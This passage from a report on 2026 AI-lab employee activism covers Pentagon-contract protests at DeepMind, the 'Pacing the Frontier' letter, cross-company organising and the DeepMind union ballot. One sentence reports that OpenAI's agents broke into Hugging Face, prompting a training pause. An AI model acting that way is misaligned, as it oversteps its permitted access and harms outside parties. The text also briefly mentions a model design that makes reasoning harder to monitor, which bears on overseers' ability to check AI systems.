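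Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of Google's Pentagon contract, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He left in the autumn, as did Sofia Liguori, who worked at DeepMind on routing power through electrical grids. She stopped work the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the letter in which she urged colleagues to "stay human". She objected to Google's work for Israel as well as for the Pentagon, and no longer believed that its technology would do more good than harm.

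Google responded to the autumn resignations by pointing to its review process and did not change the contract. The dispute may still have damaged DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported in August that current and former staff named "a bruising internal fight over defense contracts", delayed models, and prominent departures among the reasons insiders wondered whether Google had lost its way in AI.

### 2018 and 2026 compared

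| | Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who signed | Nearly 5,000, about 5 per cent | 560 to over 700, under 1 per cent |
| Contract value | $9 million or $15 million | Unpublished; the 2025 deal was worth up to $200 million |
| Secrecy | Staff learned five months after signing, with a year left to run | Staff knew of the talks, but the uses are secret |
| Penalty for refusing | Lost goodwill and weaker prospects for other contracts | Possible exclusion from military work |
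| Rivals | Ready to bid | OpenAI and xAI had already signed |
| Work withheld | The air gap, and about a dozen resignations | One known sick-out, and at least four resignations, all after signing |

The fall in signatures overstates the loss of support. Two-fifths of the 560 signatories, about 225 people, worked in the AI division, whose specialists Google finds hardest to replace. That is slightly more than signed DeepMind's letter in 2024, and Turner's private petition to Dean gathered a similar number. But staff were less united than the organisers believed. One organiser told the Financial Times that there was "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind". Liguori saw broad agreement there on Anthropic's two limits but much more debate about military work in general, and many of her colleagues accepted that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. The April letter's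 request was closer to opposing military work in general than to Anthropic's two limits.

The financial stakes had changed too. On the earlier assumptions of a 20 per cent profit and $1 million to replace each specialist, a $200 million contract is worth keeping unless more than 40 people leave. If refusing also carried a one-in-ten chance of the treatment Anthropic received, and that treatment would cost Google $2 billion in profit, managers should count another $200 million against refusing. More than 240 people would then have to leave to outweigh the contract. The probability and the loss are invented, but any serious risk of blacklisting could matter more than the price of the contract. However, replacing someone like Dean would cost far more than $1 million, so a credible threat from him to leave might have been worth hundreds of ordinary ones.

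Google also had more to lose than in 2018 because it was already a large military supplier. The Pentagon's general AI platform runs on Gemini, and *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it reached 1.5 million daily users in June, six months after its launch. In 2018 Google was still trying to enter the market and could leave Maven without disrupting much else.

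Secrecy hurt employees differently than it had over Maven. The press reported the negotiations in 2026, so employees had warning, and they spent most of that time on petitions and private appeals. Once Google signed, secrecy kept them from finding a specific abuse to object to, like the one that had led Microsoft to act in 2025.

Rivals' willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms probably mattered most in February, before OpenAI signed. If OpenAI and Google had both refused, the Pentagon would have had to rely on xAI or soften its terms. By April, Google would have lost the business by refusing, and the military would still have had two other suppliers. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway, but he thinks Google could have drawn the others into a coalition by showing independence early. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's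 AI chief, gave some support to the idea that the Pentagon needed several companies when he said that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing".

Staff also withheld much less work than in 2018. Gemini's developers, like the DeepMind staff who wrote to their leaders in 2024, had no separate military feature to refuse, and no group is known to have stopped work on the model itself. "We should have gone on strike this year," Liguori said afterwards, according to HR NEWS. "We should have stopped working."

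## Joint letters, unions and the call to slow down

Three months after Google signed its classified contract, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies jointly asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing down AI research, which they feared companies would soon automate. Their letter named no customer or contract. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it. In London, meanwhile, DeepMind's staff were trying to win recognition for a union, which could negotiate with Google instead of petitioning it.

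### Why a slowdown is harder to win than the end of a contract

Project Maven was a contract with one customer and an end date. Google could meet much of its staff's demand by declining to renew it, and reporters could check whether it had. AI development has no end date. A company sells the same models to millions of customers and makes each model more capable than the last through hundreds of separate improvements. To slow that down, staff would have to withhold work on the company's main product, which managers would defend much harder than a $9 million contract. Staff would also struggle to tell whether they had succeeded, because a company can postpone one training run and enlarge another.

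Competition adds to the difficulty, as it did for the pause letter, because if one company slows down, its rivals still determine how fast the field moves. The whole world benefits from any reduction in danger, but the company bears the burden alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

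Some invented figures illustrate the dilemma. Suppose five companies develop AI at the same pace, and each company's slowdown would spare the world $30 billion in expected harm, $0.3 billion of which would have fallen on any one company. A company that slows down alone loses $10 billion of business to the others and gains only $0.3 billion in reduced harm. If all five slow down, customers have nowhere else to go, so each company loses only $1 billion and gains $1.5 billion in reduced harm, leaving it $0.5 billion ahead. But a company that carries on while the other four slow down might win $8 billion of their business and still gain $1.2 billion in reduced harm, so it has a strong reason to break the agreement.

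Staff could enforce such an agreement by making a breach cost their company more than the $8.7 billion it would gain. If each specialist's departure cost the company $1 million, 8,700 people would have to resign, more than some of these companies employ. A strike that stopped training would need far fewer people, because it would remove the advantage the company hoped to gain by cheating. Staff can also see things that rivals and governments cannot, such as an unannounced training run.

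Employees have two main reasons to act across companies. A joint letter can show each company where the others stand, as the signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" tried to do in February. An organisation with members at several companies might also be able to detect cheating and punish it.

### Pacing the Frontier

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories came from at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Decoder reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

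*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the letter's full text. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress outrunning anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They thought society might need "the option to buy time", but said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

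The signatories of the 2026 letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks the letter succeeded because people could sign it if they wanted the option of a slowdown, whether or not they thought it was time for one. Some signatories of the 2023 pause letter disagreed with its central request. The 2026 request was small enough for most signatories to mean it, so the number of signatures is better evidence of what they believe, but the request also commits them to much less.

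The signatories' personal comments show that they agreed on little else. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, contains a copy of the list of signatories saved on launch day, with 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, even though their own executives were signing the letter. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid abuse online.

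Mowshowitz also quotes Andrew Trask's count of signatures by company on the evening of the launch. Trask found 546 at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, and divided these by the number of employees on LinkedIn to get 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 per cent. The percentages are rough, because LinkedIn relies on what people put in their profiles and the Google total of 10,219 must leave out most of the company. Still, support was by far the highest at Anthropic, where signing meant agreeing with the chief executive. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent from the list.

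Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, but open their joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also objected that "address emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought this was deliberate and worth the signatures it attracted. He also reported that critics on the other side saw the letter as a step towards international tyranny or a cover for companies' profits.

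### A letter that employers endorse

Anthropic announced its support for the petition. OpenAI said AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. The day after publication, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios.

If pressure means penalizing someone for refusing, the letter put no pressure on the employers, because the signatories neither asked them for anything nor threatened them. It was closer to companies and staff jointly lobbying the government, which had more power than either to bind every developer. A cynic might add that asking Washington for tools lets a company look cautious without giving up any revenue.

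Antitrust law is a better reason for addressing the government. It forbids many agreements that limit competition, so competitors who agree among themselves to slow down their products risk breaking it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this problem when he signed. It gives the companies a legal excuse for not acting together, as well as a commercial one. A government could exempt such an agreement or impose the slowdown itself.

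Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states have little incentive to restrain powerful technology companies because they tend to rely on those companies for national power. She concludes that action by the researchers and engineers who build AI should complement regulation. She proposes workshops in which they would design their own tools for reflection and collective action, but she has no evidence yet that the workshops would change what a company does.

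The letter probably did more to inform than to pressure. The February letter had shown where employees stood, but not what executives would do. The signatories this time included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, so each company could see that senior people at its rivals accepted the need for a plan. Employees could also quote these statements to their managers, although Google's staff had learned in 2025 how easily a company can delete such statements.

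The companies have since delivered some of what would make a slowdown possible, but they have not agreed to slow down together. Employees had asked government for the tools to do so. In early September, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", negotiated jointly and verified by outsiders. Later that month Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

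Both companies have since given METR's researchers this kind of access. Evaluators can make a future agreement easier to check, but they don't slow development by themselves. There is no public record of an agreement between the companies on pace, which is the one step no company could take alone. OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The pause shows a company can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, but it followed a security failure, not a demand from staff.

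### Quit or stay

Staff who think this is too little have to decide whether to leave. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which gave outsiders reason to believe he meant it. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will also find it hard to justify helping to build it, even if a replacement might do the same work. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, and journalists pay more attention to a researcher who gives up money than to another signatory.

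One argument for staying is that resignations can make a company harder to change from inside. Suppose that 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about its work. If 60 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who are not worried, only 40 remain to argue, refuse tasks or vote for a union, although each of the 60 may have had good reasons to leave. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people about to leave might do better to threaten to quit unless they get something specific. They should get legal advice first, because employers are good at identifying dissenters. Some check how often each person opened a leaked document, because they expect people who agonise over a leak to reread the document.

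Sofia Liguori's story shows that resigning and organising can support each other. She had considered not returning to DeepMind after her maternity leave. According to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, a colleague who was resigning on ethical grounds put her in touch with the union organisers, and she stayed another year to organise. In February 2026 she helped arrange a demonstration outside the London office, with banners such as "No AI in the kill chain". Current employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity after her resignation may have made managers more cautious with the union.

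But Liguori and Coxon left because of different dangers. She told interviewers that the danger was "a specific human choice" to deploy AI without limits, and that attention to rogue models lets executives avoid responsibility. People who fear extinction and people who oppose a military contract may both want a say in their employer's decisions, but they may make different demands.

### The argument for unions

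Alexander wants safety-minded staff to organise, but does not think they need a formally recognised union. He suggests that a few researchers could form a group, called a council if "union" sounds too hostile, and negotiate. He argues that warehouse workers need the law to stop their employer replacing them, but a company that could lose a dozen top AI researchers will want to talk to them anyway. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is already helping interested employees.

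Alexander thinks many safety demands are also about working conditions, so labour law would protect them. His examples are whistleblower protection, auditing requirements and the staffing of safety teams. He also includes automated AI research, because it would abolish the researchers' own jobs. Staff can still strike over other demands, he points out, but their employer can then fire them. He expects companies to avoid this because replacing dozens of leading researchers would be nearly impossible and firing them would make national news.

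His most original suggestion is that staff at competing companies could coordinate their refusals. Suppose OpenAI's managers want researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. The researchers could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if their company built one. If Anthropic's staff agreed, each group could refuse without giving the other company an advantage. In an extreme case, the two groups could work out the beginnings of a pause, which governments might later adopt. A staff group could also make an executive's promises more believable, because its members would object if the executive broke them.

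The strikes that would matter most are generally the most vulnerable legally. A demand to abandon a model design is hard to present as a complaint about working conditions, and labour board lawyers rejected a similar attempt by Microsoft's protesters in 2026. Alexander concedes that even the argument that "AI would destroy the world" would probably fail, because working conditions would be harmed no more than everything else. Strikes over another company's conduct carry a further risk. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against dockworkers who had refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan, holding that they had illegally boycotted employers with no part in the dispute. Anthropic's staff would be legally safer striking over Anthropic's conduct than over OpenAI's.

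The idea depends on antitrust law being more lenient towards unions than towards companies. But American courts exempt unions only when they pursue their own interests and don't combine with businesses. If Altman and Amodei quietly welcomed a joint strike that spared them an expensive race, a court might treat the staff agreement as a disguised agreement between their companies. Alexander admits that his example may be borderline, depending on how far it looked like "a nod-and-wink deal" and how political the demand was. He would go ahead anyway, because he expects advanced AI to arrive before the court cases finish and the penalties to be light. Employees who relied on this blogger's forecast would be taking a large legal risk.

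The argument also relies heavily on companies being unwilling to fire scarce staff. Google dismissed dozens of protesters over Nimbus in 2024, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Neither case involved a company's leading model builders acting together, so they do not refute Alexander. But the people most likely to join a safety union are safety researchers, who have the least reason to strike for a slowdown because a strike would stop the work they want to continue. The staff who could stop a training run often hold equity that rises in value with each successful model, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees used their strongest threat to save the company. Even a successful pact between two companies would not bind others, and Alexander acknowledges that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer.

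### The DeepMind ballot

Staff at DeepMind in London have chosen the formal route that Alexander thinks American AI workers will avoid. In a ballot reported in early May 2026, 98 per cent of voters backed seeking union recognition. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) described this as a staff vote, but only members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) could take part. Google pointed out to Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize".

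In Britain, an employer that recognises a union agrees to let it negotiate for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. Most recognition is voluntary. If an employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition. *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the union must first show that 10 per cent of the proposed unit are members (120 people if the unit is an office of 1,200) and that no other independent union already represents any of the unit's staff. The committee then decides whether the unit is compatible with managing the company effectively.

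Changes to the law on 6 April 2026 made the next stage easier. Under the old rules, a union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of the whole unit. A simple majority of votes is now enough, according to the government's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. At DeepMind, the union would have needed at least 480 votes under the old rules. Under the new rules, if 600 people vote, 301 votes in favour would be enough to win recognition for all 1,200.

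The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite wrote to Google in May, giving it ten working days to respond. In November 2025 the Central Arbitration Committee had published a decision on an earlier application by both unions concerning Google. On 20 May Google refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters reported that this opened a window of 20 working days, extendable by agreement, after which the unions could go to the committee. The CWU called the talks "an historic first" in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

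On 1 December, more than six months after the first letter, Steinhorn wrote that the ballot in the 1,200-person office would take place soon and that organisers hoped for a turnout above half. The result is unknown. An employer's opposition does not make defeat certain, but a ballot at the video game company Rockstar the week before shows that union members can misjudge their colleagues. Rockstar's British staff voted 75.3 per cent against recognition on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Under the new rules, a committed minority can win when few people vote, but not when almost everyone does. At Rockstar's turnout, DeepMind's unions would need about 560 votes.

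The staff's demands go beyond those of most unions. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists four: an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military, the return of the scrapped pledge on weapons and surveillance, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one employee said that management had ignored petitions with hundreds of signatures and answered questions at staff meetings with lines from its communications team. The employee also said that if negotiations failed, staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. Managers might find such a strike hard to prove, because much honest research also fails, and strikers would find it equally hard to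 tell whether their colleagues had joined in.

Management first told staff that unions were undemocratic, and now argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. It is largely right about what the law can compel, because an order for recognition under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 covers only pay, hours and holiday unless both sides agree to more. But the act's general definition of collective bargaining includes the "allocation of work or duties", so Google is free to negotiate over who works on what. British law protects strikes only when they relate mainly to such employment matters. A strike for the right to decline military projects could reasonably claim that protection, but a strike to end Google's contract with Israel would have a weak claim.

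The narrowest demand, a right to refuse, is therefore the easiest to defend in law, and it might also last longest. Lewis Silkin notes that unions can rarely enforce a collective agreement in court, but some of its terms can become part of each employee's contract, and the employee can enforce those. A right to refuse in 1,200 contracts would be harder for Google to remove than the list of exclusions in its AI Principles, which it deleted without asking anyone.

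On its own, however, such a right would protect the person who refuses, but Google could give the work to somebody else. It would restrain the company only if enough people used it. It would also do little for researchers who improve Gemini, because they have no separate military part of it to refuse. Semafor thought the union's main effects might be bad publicity and a reason for Google to invest less in Britain.

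The drive may still encourage others. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reported in November that another union, Prospect, had won the right to speak to Google's British staff. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some staff at Anthropic were coming round to organising, although colleagues there trusted their founder more than most. In America, 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs are in a union, against about 10 per cent of other workers.

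### Whether automation weakens staff

Both Alexander and the DeepMind organisers think that staff should act soon, because AI may make them replaceable. Alexander thinks this could start as early as 2027. Company figures partly support this concern. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

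None of these figures measures how many people a company could do without. Writing code is only one part of research, and people still choose most of the problems and check the results. People also supervise the work that Claude "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Claims that automation is close also appeal to both companies' investors.

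An outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

Partial automation could give more bargaining power to the researchers whose work AI can't yet do. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 research tasks a month and each of its 100 researchers completes ten. If 20 of them strike, it loses a fifth of its output. Now suppose AI does 800 of the tasks, and the other 200, such as choosing experiments and judging results, are needed to make those 800 useful. Twenty researchers can do the 200 tasks, and if they strike, the laboratory's research stops. They keep this power only until AI can do those tasks too.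 The other 80 researchers, who have less to do, may also be willing to replace them.

So far there is little sign that companies need their researchers less. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its personnel department worries about people leaving. Automation may reduce disclosures before it weakens strikes, because a company whose AI does most of the work has fewer people who know of any hidden danger. In the earlier example, where each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the danger, reducing their number from 100 to 20 lowers the chance that anyone reveals it from 87 to 33 per cent.

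Anyone who hopes to build a union first also has little time. The DeepMind unions asked for recognition in May 2026 and had not reached a ballot by December. A campaign elsewhere that began in July 2027 and moved at the same speed would still have had no ballot by early 2028, within weeks of the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher.
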